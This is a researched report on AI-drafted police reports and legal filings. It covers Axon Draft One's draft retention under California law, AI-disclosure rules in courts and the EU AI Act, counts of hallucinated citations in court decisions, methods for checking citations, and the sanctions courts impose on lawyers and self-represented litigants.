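When California's governor signed SB 524, EFF noted that Axon could change Draft One, officers could save drafts themselves, or departments could stop using the product. Axon told KVPR that it would comply with the law, and it changed the product. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a retention feature planned for December 2025, for American agencies only.

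The feature is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. A department that doesn't turn it on still loses its first drafts. When it is on, administrators can download drafts as plain text and search them by officer, by recording or, in Axon's own records system, by report. The system logs each download and deletion.

Axon saves only the text that the officer sees before inserting it into the report editor, so a department has to compare that draft with the final report to find what changed. This appears to satisfy SB 524, which only requires the first draft to be kept.

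The saved draft can still mislead, because some of its content may have come from the officer. Before generating a draft, an officer can type or speak extra details, which Draft One works into the narrative. Axon records that the officer supplied details but doesn't store the details themselves. If a saved draft says that an assault victim refused transport, and nobody says so on the recording, a reader can't tell whether the officer added the claim or the model invented it. Keeping the officer's input would show which, but neither SB 524 nor Axon's feature requires it.

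Agencies can also delete drafts too early. Axon's evidence system has an optional setting that deletes drafts once all the recordings they were based on have been deleted. If an agency keeps reports longer than video, that setting would breach California's rule, and Axon advises such agencies to leave it off. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative as part of a partial seal deletes the whole original draft but keeps the report, so a California department would need to download the draft before redacting.

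Agencies can set Draft One to add a notice automatically as a header or footer, but officers can delete it. The default acknowledgement names Draft One and Axon but lacks the sentence California requires, so a department there would have to write its own. In it, officers also vouch that the report accurately reflects their "recollection", whereas SB 524 requires them to verify that the facts are true.

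Officers using Axon's evidence system can also copy up to half the draft in small pieces before the software asks them to sign the acknowledgement. The audit trail would still show that they had requested a draft.

The logs have improved in other ways. In July 2025 EFF found no way for a department to export a list of everyone who had used Draft One, but the 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers all of an agency's users. The logs also record the type of incident, the level of charges and whether there was an arrest. A supervisor can therefore see whether an officer who was blocked from drafting a felony report changed the entry to a misdemeanour and tried again.

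### Disclosure to courts

Lawyers' filings raised the same issue earlier. After *Mata v. Avianca*, some American judges began to require lawyers to disclose their use of AI. Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Philadelphia, issued such an order in June 2023 and also required lawyers to certify that their citations were accurate. Other courts decided against special rules. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certification rule in November 2023 and dropped it the next year. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, courts should not require disclosure in a pleading.

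Canada's Federal Court asks for a declaration when a document prepared for a case contains AI-generated content. The Supreme Court of New South Wales is stricter about evidence. Since February 2025 it has barred the use of generative AI to write the content of affidavits and witness statements, and these documents must state that nobody used it that way. An affidavit is supposed to contain what the witness knows, so who chose the words matters more in an affidavit than in a lawyer's argument.

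Supporters of disclosure want judges and opponents to know when a filing needs closer checking. Critics answer that a lawyer who signs a filing already has a duty to check it, whatever tool the lawyer used. As AI becomes part of ordinary search and writing software, nearly every filing might need a notice, and readers would learn to skip it.

Another objection concerns work product, the American protection for material that lawyers and parties prepare for litigation. Disclosing that a lawyer used ChatGPT reveals almost nothing about strategy, but disclosing the prompts could reveal a great deal, including which arguments the lawyer thought were weak. For this reason, a federal judge in California treated lawyers' prompts as protected in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024).

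In February 2026 two federal courts ruled differently on whether material from litigants' own use of chatbots was protected. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected material that a criminal defendant had prepared with Claude without direction from his lawyers. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan treated material about an unrepresented plaintiff's use of AI in the case as work product and refused to order its disclosure. The plaintiff was doing the job a lawyer would have done, which may explain much of the difference.

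Neither case was about police drafts. Police write reports as part of their ordinary duties, so a department would have a weaker claim to this protection than a lawyer preparing an argument. If a draft contains something that helps the accused, *Brady* could require the prosecution to disclose it.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets separate labelling duties for the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them. Makers of systems that generate text must mark the output so that a machine can detect it as artificial. This duty doesn't apply when a system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in.

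An organisation that uses AI to write text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't have to if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime are also exempt.

Article 50's disclosure duty usually wouldn't cover an ordinary police report or asylum summary, because nobody publishes it to inform the public. The duty could cover a published government study, but the exception for human review might then remove it. Under a similar rule, Deloitte could have argued that it didn't have to tell readers of its Australian report that it had used a model, because its staff had reviewed the model's work. Article 50 doesn't specify how thorough a review must be.

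The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, gave makers of systems already on the market a few more months to add machine-readable marks.

### Whether labels make readers check

Without a label, readers may have no reason to suspect that a model wrote a text. Police supervisors, for example, failed to identify Draft One reports. But knowing that a model wrote something doesn't help a reader judge whether it is true. Altay and Gilardi tested labels on news headlines with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. If readers treated police reports the same way, a label would lower their trust in accurate reports as well as false ones.

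Labels don't always reduce trust. In a 2025 experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, about 1,600 Americans read AI-generated arguments about public policy. Most believed the authorship labels, but the labels didn't significantly change how persuasive the arguments were or how accurate people thought they were. Labels may matter more for headlines, because a reader can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it but has little else to judge a headline by. Police narratives are like headlines in this respect, since most readers weren't at the scene.

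Both experiments measured what people believed, not whether a label led anyone to open a source. Their participants weren't jurors weighing evidence or prosecutors with access to a recording. A prosecutor who sees a label might watch the recording, or might trust the report a little less without watching it.

An agency can build checks into its procedure instead of leaving them to each reader. Boulder, for example, compares AI-assisted reports with video every month. Labels make it easy to find the reports to sample. If the agency also keeps the first draft, an auditor can see whether the officer corrected the model's errors, missed them or added new ones.

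## Checking citations and quotations before a filing

A legal brief is easier to check than a police report, for which an auditor needs the recording and perhaps the first draft. A brief mostly cites published court decisions that anyone can look up. Even so, courts around the world have written more than 2,300 decisions about filings that contained hallucinated material.

### What the Charlotin database counts

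Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting these decisions in a database in April 2025. He includes a decision if the court did more than mention the use of AI in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's allegation is not normally enough, although the database includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

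The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge ignored or mentioned only in passing. Many of its entries record only a warning or an order to explain, not a punishment. Coverage is strongest for the United States, where court information is easier to get.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total at the end of 2025, about 90% of which came from that year. Vaquill, which sells legal data, recorded the October 2026 total. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the newest count.

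| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| 30 May 2026 | 1,522 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Charlotin added 662 decisions to the database in the 133 days from 30 May to 10 October, but some of them were months old. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. That adds up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from before 2026. The database listed only 712 at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about a quarter of those 944 later.

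Late additions make the decline during 2026 hard to interpret. The total for 2025 and earlier grew by a third. If the third quarter's total grows as much, it will reach about 500, more than the first quarter's current total. The first quarter's total may grow too, but Charlotin has had longer to find those decisions. The fourth quarter was only 54 days old when Robert's article appeared.

Better detection can raise the number of recorded cases even if people file no more false citations. Volunteers set up alerts in legal databases for phrases such as "fabricated cases", according to a news report quoted by the blogger Currier. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, also put notices on decisions that discuss false citations. A librarian at the UNC Law Library found new cases through an alert for the wording of Westlaw's notice, until the company changed that wording.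 In early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its notice on 889 and Westlaw on 797.

The count can't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. The number is probably rising. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection. *Pro Se Automation* reports that, excluding cases filed by prisoners, people without lawyers filed 16.8% of federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025, up from a long-term level of about 11%.

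In April 2026, Charlotin said in OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that the rate was still increasing, and described a day with ten cases from ten different courts. By November, Charlotin was attributing the decline largely to better models, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Better models are a plausible cause, but the count would also fall if models invented fewer cases and made more errors that judges are less likely to notice.

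### Who files false citations, and with which tools

Most of the American decisions concern people without lawyers. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 12 October.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025. They involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Lawyers for the plaintiff were responsible in 56% of the cases and lawyers for the defendant in 31%. The rest were in areas such as bankruptcy and family law.

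Small practices dominate the American profession, and Pfefferkorn didn't compare their share of the errors with their share of all filings, so these figures don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. A lawyer working alone may have less time and nobody else to check the citations, while a large firm may catch more errors before filing. But the sample also included two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

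Courts usually don't say which tool produced the error, often because they don't know. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified one. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Claude in five. A year later Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. About half of these named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear most often because more people use it, so these counts can't show which tool is most reliable.

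A tool can also introduce errors when it isn't being used for legal research. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) points out that the database includes cases involving Grammarly, a writing assistant. A lawyer might describe a case accurately, then ask software to tighten the paragraph and get back a version that changes what the court decided.

### Tests of legal research tools

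Some vendors advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI alongside GPT-4, and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for the three legal tools. Those rates can't be applied to the products on sale in late 2026. Charlotin has also tracked the vendors' marketing. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), most of the main vendors overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly.

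In 2026, the legal AI company Harvey evaluated whole briefs written by models. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, summarises the results for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Hicks doesn't say how often any of this happened.

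Other tests from 2026, such as CanLegalRAGBench's on Canadian cases and Demir's on missing holdings, measured narrower tasks. Neither shows what share of the citations in a finished brief would be wrong. To get that figure for a particular tool, a lawyer would have to check a sample of its work.

### Why a small error rate matters in a long brief

Suppose a model gets 2% of citations wrong and a brief has 30 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.98 to the 30th power, or about 0.55. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 45%. To bring that chance below 5%, the error rate would have to be no more than about one citation in 600.

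A check before filing reduces errors, much as a better model would. If the check catches nine errors in ten, the remaining error rate is 0.2% and the chance of at least one error falls to about 6%. If it catches only invented cases, and these make up half the errors, the chance falls only to 26%.

Errors probably aren't independent. A model that misunderstands a legal question may get several citations wrong for the same reason, and the brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited at least six invented cases. Suppose the 30 citations came in ten groups of three, each either all right or all wrong. The average would still be 0.6 errors per brief, but the chance of having any would fall to 18%, and a brief with any errors would have at least three. A lawyer who finds one false citation should therefore suspect the others, especially those on the same point.

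### Four checks, in order

For each citation, the person checking needs to answer four questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Do the quoted words appear in it?
3. Does it support the point?
4. Is it still good law?

The order saves time, since there is no point in searching an invented case for a quotation.

Software is good at checking whether a cited case exists. The Free Law Project's website, CourtListener, has a free page that looks up one citation at a time. If someone pastes in a whole paragraph, it looks up only the first citation it finds. Developers can use a separate service to check every citation in a brief against a database of more than 18 million citations.

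Even when a citation search finds a match, someone has to compare the case names, because the volume and page number may belong to a different case. Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked an invented case by mistake to the real one with the same citation. A search can also fail for a real case, because the database lacks the decision or the citation contains a typing error.

The checker also has to find the case in a source other than the tool that supplied it. When the court in *Mata* asked for the decisions, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge attached one of these fake decisions to the ruling as an example, and for a few days Westlaw and Lexis both carried the fake decision's full text, with links to other invented cases. Both companies then replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

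A text search of the real opinion can find the quoted words. An exact search may miss a genuine quotation if the lawyer has shortened it or changed a word in brackets, so it helps to search for a few distinctive words. Even a successful search can mislead, because the words may come from a dissenting judge or from a passage in which the court describes an argument before rejecting it.

Checking whether a case supports the point it is cited for takes a careful reading of the case, as Hicks says. Software can find the passage most likely to support the point, and the lawyer can then read it in context. If the software can't find one, the citation needs a closer look. Charlotin has developed an automated reference checker, PelAIkan, that also looks for hallucinations. But a model asked to judge whether a case supports a sentence can make the same kinds of mistake as the model that wrote the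 sentence. The automated judge in the Canadian test, for example, raised many false alarms.

A later court may have overturned or limited a cited decision. A citator, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, tracks how later decisions treat a case and flags those that weaken it. A flag still needs interpretation, because the later court may have rejected only a part of the decision that the brief doesn't rely on.

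Commercial citators require paid subscriptions. The Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it against examples prepared with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. Until it is ready, many people without lawyers can check for free that a case exists but may have trouble learning whether it is still good law.

Reading each case carefully takes the most time. If a lawyer needs ten minutes per case, 30 citations take five hours, which could be more than the model saved in drafting the brief. That gives lawyers a reason to check only that the cases exist, or to give the job to someone who has time to do only that. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require verification that the legal authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". Looking up a case is enough to confirm that it exists, but verifying that it is accurately cited should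 mean at least checking the quotations, and arguably also what the case decided.

Some errors pass all four checks. A brief can cite good law accurately and still concede a point that the client could have won. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice that.

### Real cases, false law

Invented cases were still the most common error in December 2025, according to Social Science Space. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi observed that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

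Charlotin's entries from May 2026 suggest that false quotations and misrepresented sources now mostly appear alongside invented authorities rather than in place of them. Of the 50 most recent decisions listed on 30 May, 48 have a type of error recorded. In 42 of these, the filing contained an invented case, rule or other item. In 36, it contained a false quotation or a misrepresented source, usually alongside something invented. Checking that each cited item exists would therefore have revealed a problem in most of these filings, but a lawyer who only deleted the invented cases would often have left other errors behind.

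The balance may well shift further from invented cases to misstated ones. A tool that searches real cases is less likely to invent one, but the model can still misdescribe what the court decided. Lawyers can also find and remove invented cases with a quick lookup, which won't show whether a holding is misstated. Misstatements are harder to count because lawyers made them long before they had language models. If a judge treats one as ordinary bad argument and doesn't mention AI, it never enters the database.

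On 22 January 2026, the plaintiffs in a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery filed a brief that a lawyer had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later, the defendants pointed out invented citations, false quotations and statements of law that the cited cases didn't support. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that nobody had properly verified the citations, blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief that still contained a false statement of law.

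According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will, in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), the correction removed the quotation marks from the erroneous statements but kept the statements. When the defendants objected, the plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the authorities were real and supported the arguments, and complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with the plaintiffs before telling the court. Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer submits false citations.

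One of the remaining statements was that Delaware courts recognise that "fiduciaries almost always have personal financial stakes" aligned with the organisations they serve. A fiduciary is someone, such as a company director, who must act in another's interest. The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 Delaware decision. A citation lookup would have found the case, and the corrected brief presented the statement as a paraphrase, so there were no quoted words to search for. But *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit, and Will found that the idea in the brief appears nowhere in it, which anyone could have seen by reading the case alongside the brief.

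Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to find. A quotation can easily be proved false by checking whether the words are in the opinion. If the same words appear as a paraphrase, the lawyer can defend them as an interpretation, and the opponent has to explain what the whole case is about.

The lawyer knew about these risks. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. The tool helped draft and condense the arguments, and a junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations. The signer then filed the brief without personally verifying the authorities or looking at the citations again. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics.

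A federal court in Oregon had already rejected a similar correction in December 2025, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Vaquill, the lawyers deleted invented cases but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support, and the court held that this was not a correction. The lawyers had kept their conclusions after removing the sources, as had the US officials who found new studies to support the claims in their health report.

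A proper correction starts with the statement of law. If the cited case doesn't support it, the lawyer has to find one that does, change the statement to match what the courts have held, or remove it. Any replacement citation needs the same four checks. Masnick (2026) describes how lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, cited invented cases in a brief and then included more of them in the corrected version.

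## Who answers for a false filing, and what courts impose

Whoever signs a court filing answers for every citation in it, including any that a colleague or a model supplied. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and another signed the brief. On 22 June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to jointly pay a $5,000 penalty. They also had to write to their client and to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed an invented opinion. By June 2026, other courts had cited the decision at least 265 times, according to the UNC Law Library.

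### What a signature promises

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers civil cases in US federal trial courts. By signing a filing, a lawyer certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. The lawyer must have reached that view after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the filing, but a judge can order the signer to explain it without giving that time. The penalty can't exceed what is needed to deter the signer and others from doing the same thing.

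This rule doesn't always cover false quotations. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, a government lawyer filed a brief that contained false quotations and misstated what real cases decided. The brief's legal arguments were still valid, so Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers relied instead on federal courts' inherent power to punish people who deceive them or abuse their procedures.

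Each state also has rules of professional conduct, which require lawyers to be competent, be truthful with courts and supervise their staff. A judge who suspects a violation can report it to the state's disciplinary authorities, who can seek the lawyer's suspension or disbarment.

In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales said in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, heard together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cited authorities didn't exist, and the solicitor had taken them from his own client's research. The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using AI and couldn't explain where the invented cases came from. The court didn't have to settle whether she had used it, because she had no acceptable explanation for putting the cases before a judge.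 It referred both lawyers to their regulators.

### Why blaming the tool fails

The government lawyer in *Fivehouse* said he had meant to check the AI's work. Judge Numbers replied that the lawyer had chosen to use the tool and had told his assistant to file the brief, even though anyone could foresee that a model might invent legal authority. Excusing the failure to check would give lawyers a reason not to do it.

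Using a reputable product does not excuse a false filing either. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer drafted two briefs with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company that owns Westlaw. The judges said lawyers must understand how even a trusted legal vendor's tool can go wrong.

Courts have also rejected the defence that the lawyer meant no harm. Judge Brian Furuya of the Arizona Court of Appeals wrote that accepting it "would legitimize reckless indifference to the truth", according to Small (2026), in *AZ Court of Appeals*. Justice McCool (2026), in *Ibach v. Stewart*, similarly reasoned for the Alabama Supreme Court that fake citations waste the same time whether a lawyer includes them intentionally, recklessly or negligently.

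Intent can still determine which penalties are available.

| Power | What the court must find about the signer |
|---|---|
| Rule 11, at an opponent's request | No reasonable inquiry, even if the signer honestly believed the citation |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | In some courts, bad faith as well |
| Inherent power, to make the signer pay an opponent's legal fees | Bad faith |
| Inherent power, for a reprimand or other sanction | Unsettled; some cases suggest bad faith |
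| Alabama's rule on frivolous appeals | No particular intent; a baseless brief was enough in *Ibach* |
| Professional rules on competence and supervision | Carelessness can be enough |
| Professional rule against false statements to a court | Knowledge that the statement was false |
| Contempt of court in England | Knowledge that the material was false, or no honest belief that it was true |

Courts can find bad faith without proof that a lawyer knew a citation was false. Internet Cases' *Immigration attorney hit with sanctions for using Claude* describes a lawyer who was ill and working to an urgent deadline to stop a client's deportation. The lawyer knew that AI tools invent things but didn't check the quotations in a brief drafted with Claude. The court found bad faith because the lawyer had either consciously avoided checking or ignored the other side's warning that the quotations were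 fake.

A lawyer's later explanations can also count as evidence. In *Fivehouse*, the government lawyer first blamed a "clerical" error and an unfinished draft. He admitted using AI only when Judge Numbers questioned him under oath about the citations. He then said he had panicked after saving another document over his draft on 22 December 2025. He filed the response the next day, although it wasn't due until 30 December. Numbers didn't believe the explanation and concluded that he had knowingly filed false material.

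### From a warning to dismissal

Courts have responded to false citations in very different ways:

- Warning: in July 2026 a federal judge in Michigan told the government to keep nonexistent cases out of its filings but imposed no penalty, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026).
- Costs: a Michigan lawyer cited nonexistent cases at trial and on appeal, then filed an AI-assisted correction with similar errors. The state's Court of Appeals ordered the lawyer to pay the opponent's expenses personally, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Barber v. Morawa* (2026).
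- Fine: in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi fined a lawyer $2,500.
- Removal: in *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and three nearby states, replaced the lawyer and refused to pay for his work on the appeal.
- Referral for discipline: a bankruptcy judge published a reprimand and sent it to bar authorities in Alabama and Georgia. The lawyer also had to give it to every client, opposing lawyer and judge in her active cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*.
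- Dismissal: in *Ibach*, the Alabama Supreme Court threw out the clients' appeal.

A court can combine several of these measures. In *Farris*, the judges also sent their opinion to disciplinary authorities. They had become suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". The brief contained three false quotations and claimed that a court had reversed a longer sentence when it had upheld it. The lawyer had spent six hours on the draft without catching these errors. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, and he admitted everything promptly.

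Honesty usually helps more than it did in *Farris*. In March 2026 a federal public defender in North Carolina volunteered to a court that her sentencing memorandum cited invented cases, and the court let her file a corrected one. In *Fletcher*, the judges said they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with a ruling four days earlier by the federal appeals court in Chicago and concluded that courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish a failure to do so.

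Repaying an opponent can cost far more than a fine. The fines Numbers listed ranged from $1,000 to $6,000. The lawyer in *Ibach* had to pay the other side $17,200 in fees and costs. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his use of AI, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

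Amir (2026), in *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'*, reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it. Courts often learn about false citations from the opposing side, so when the lawyers on both sides are careless, the judge has to find the false citations without that help.

### When the client loses too

*Ibach* began as a family dispute over two trusts. The opponent's brief pointed out several invented cases and false quotations in the opening brief. The lawyer then apologised in a footnote for misquoting two articles and promised, "The mistake will not recur." The next sentence cited two more cases that don't exist. Justice Cook found it hard to imagine how this could happen unless the lawyer had used AI to write the apology.

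The clients' trial lawyer, who hadn't signed the appeal briefs, asked to file new ones. The court refused because a second chance would be unfair to the opponent.

The justices disagreed about whether the clients should lose their appeal because of their lawyer's conduct. Justice Sellers argued that a lawyer is the client's agent, and that these clients had surely never authorised fake citations. Sellers found no error in the trial court's judgment and would have upheld it on the merits. Cook also thought that courts should generally punish the lawyer and keep dismissal as one of the last resorts, but accepted it here because the conduct was so bad.

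The clients would have lost either way. But if the trial court had made a mistake, dismissal would have left it uncorrected because of something their lawyer did. They could sue the lawyer, but they would need more money and another lawyer they could trust.

Other courts have protected the client. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit ordered a new lawyer for the defendant and a new briefing schedule. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case, the opening brief contained several fabricated citations and quotations. The Ninth Circuit granted the clients' petition in November 2025 and dealt with the lawyers' conduct in a separate opinion the following June. Protecting the client seems fairer than dismissal when the court can still work out the law, although it means extra work for the judges.

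Justice Mendheim agreed with dismissing the appeal in *Ibach* but objected to other parts of the penalty. The majority ordered the lawyer to pay double court costs to the court, but the rule it cited provides for payment to the opponent. The majority also required him to have another lawyer sign anything he files there, with no end date. Mendheim suggested amending the rules to deal with AI misuse, and McCool agreed.

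### Dividing blame among lawyers and firms

A false citation may pass through several people before anyone files it. Under Rule 11, a firm normally shares responsibility for a violation by one of its lawyers or employees. Courts have more freedom to decide who was at fault when they use their inherent power.

In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco disqualified three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow from an Alabama case. She held three of the five lawyers who had signed the motion responsible: the partner who had used ChatGPT, a lawyer involved in the drafting, and the leader of their practice group, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. By then Butler Snow had hired another firm to check citations from the five lawyers' federal cases since April 2023, a job that took 28 lawyers.

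Judge Manasco cited Butler Snow's repeated warnings to its lawyers about AI as a reason why a fine and reprimand weren't enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025). A firm's policy can therefore make its lawyers look worse, because they can't say they weren't warned. The policy doesn't prove that the firm checked whether they followed it. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known firms, had to apologise for AI errors in a court filing in April 2026.

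Out-of-state lawyers often have to work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the court who may do little of the drafting. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The judge did not fine the local lawyer, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it.

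That is a reasonable way to divide a penalty, but it would be a poor excuse for signing a filing without checking it. Courts require local counsel partly so that someone they know has looked at the filing. A lawyer who receives a brief too late to check it can ask for more time or refuse to sign.

Lawyers also answer for work they delegate. In *Farris*, a staff member uploaded the case documents to CoCounsel to produce the first draft. The judges held that relying on "staff" to supervise AI-generated work fell short of the lawyer's duty. In *Ayinde*, the High Court said heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms must take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply.

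### Government lawyers

False citations are especially worrying in government filings because the government can detain people and has far more resources than most of its opponents. In the Michigan case, an immigration judge had agreed to release a man on a $35,000 bond, but the government kept him detained while it appealed. He asked a federal court to intervene. In May 2026 the government argued that the court had no authority to do so and cited *Taylor v. Hott*, which it described as a Sixth Circuit decision.

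Judge Hala Jarbou looked up the government's citation and found an unrelated ruling on commercial arbitration. No federal case had the cited name or contained the quoted words. The order, quoted in Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up*, dismissed the case as moot because the 90-day hold on the man's release had ended. According to Raw Story, court records show that Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, submitted every government filing in the case. The head of a department that size probably didn't draft a routine brief, so his name is little evidence of who failed to check it.

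In *Fivehouse*, by contrast, the court knew who had written the brief. Numbers initially asked why the entire US attorney's office shouldn't share responsibility, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing*. The head of the office apologised, told staff to check every quotation "with your eyes", and required every lawyer there to take two ethics courses. The brief's author told the court that his supervisor had approved his first explanation, but Numbers didn't believe he had been candid with the supervisor.

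Numbers publicly reprimanded only the lawyer who wrote the filing. He wrote that a heavier sanction would ordinarily be justified, but the lawyer had already lost his job after 17 years in the office, which cost him more than a typical fine would have.

On 17 November 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's lawyers, disclosed that it had referred two of them for possible discipline over their use of AI. One had misled a judge about how AI errors got into a filing, and the other had given confidential documents to a public AI service, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026). Another unit must decide whether to recommend action to state bar authorities. The office didn't name either lawyer. The first case resembles *Fivehouse*, where the office was investigating the filing's author,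 but nothing published connects either referral to the Michigan filing.

Outside discipline matters more if internal discipline is weak. Goudsward and Heath (2026), in *At Trump’s DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct complaints soar*, report that shrinking staffs and fear of political retribution have largely sidelined the Justice Department's two internal watchdogs. The November referrals show that one of them still acts in some cases, but not how many cases it never takes up.

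### People without lawyers

Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves, but judges usually expect less of them. In the Arizona case, a man was fighting his sister over their mother's estate. Six of the eight citations in his opening brief were faulty, including two to cases that don't exist. He readily admitted that he had used AI and checked nothing. He hadn't seen the guide to AI tools on the court's own website.

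The judges could have fined him or held him in contempt. Because he wasn't a lawyer and said he hadn't meant to deceive anyone, they ordered him to pay only the part of his sister's legal fees that the false citations had caused. He also lost the appeal, since he had no valid authority left to support his claims.

It can be hard to tell who wrote a self-represented person's filings. In *Andre v. Warden*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, a prisoner said that he had made all the substantive decisions about his filings. The government then produced emails between his prison account and a service called "Nuline Legal". If a service like this uses a language model and gets the law wrong, the prisoner has still signed the filing, and the service may never appear before the judge.

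The argument for allowing AI is that many people can't afford a lawyer, and a model can explain a procedure, organise facts and turn a grievance into something a court can act on. The Arizona judges acknowledged that AI could help in this way, provided that the person who signs the filing checks that the cases are real and accurately cited. A ban would be hard to enforce and would mainly affect people with no other help.

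The opponent, however, has to answer whatever is filed. A language model can generate a page of plausible citations in seconds, but a lawyer may need hours to show what is wrong with them. If the person who filed them has no money, an order to pay for those hours may be worthless. The opponent may also be poor, for example a tenant or a former spouse. Other cases also wait while the judge searches for decisions that don't exist.

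People without lawyers can also expose false citations. The plaintiff in *Fivehouse*, who was representing himself, noticed the government's false quotations.

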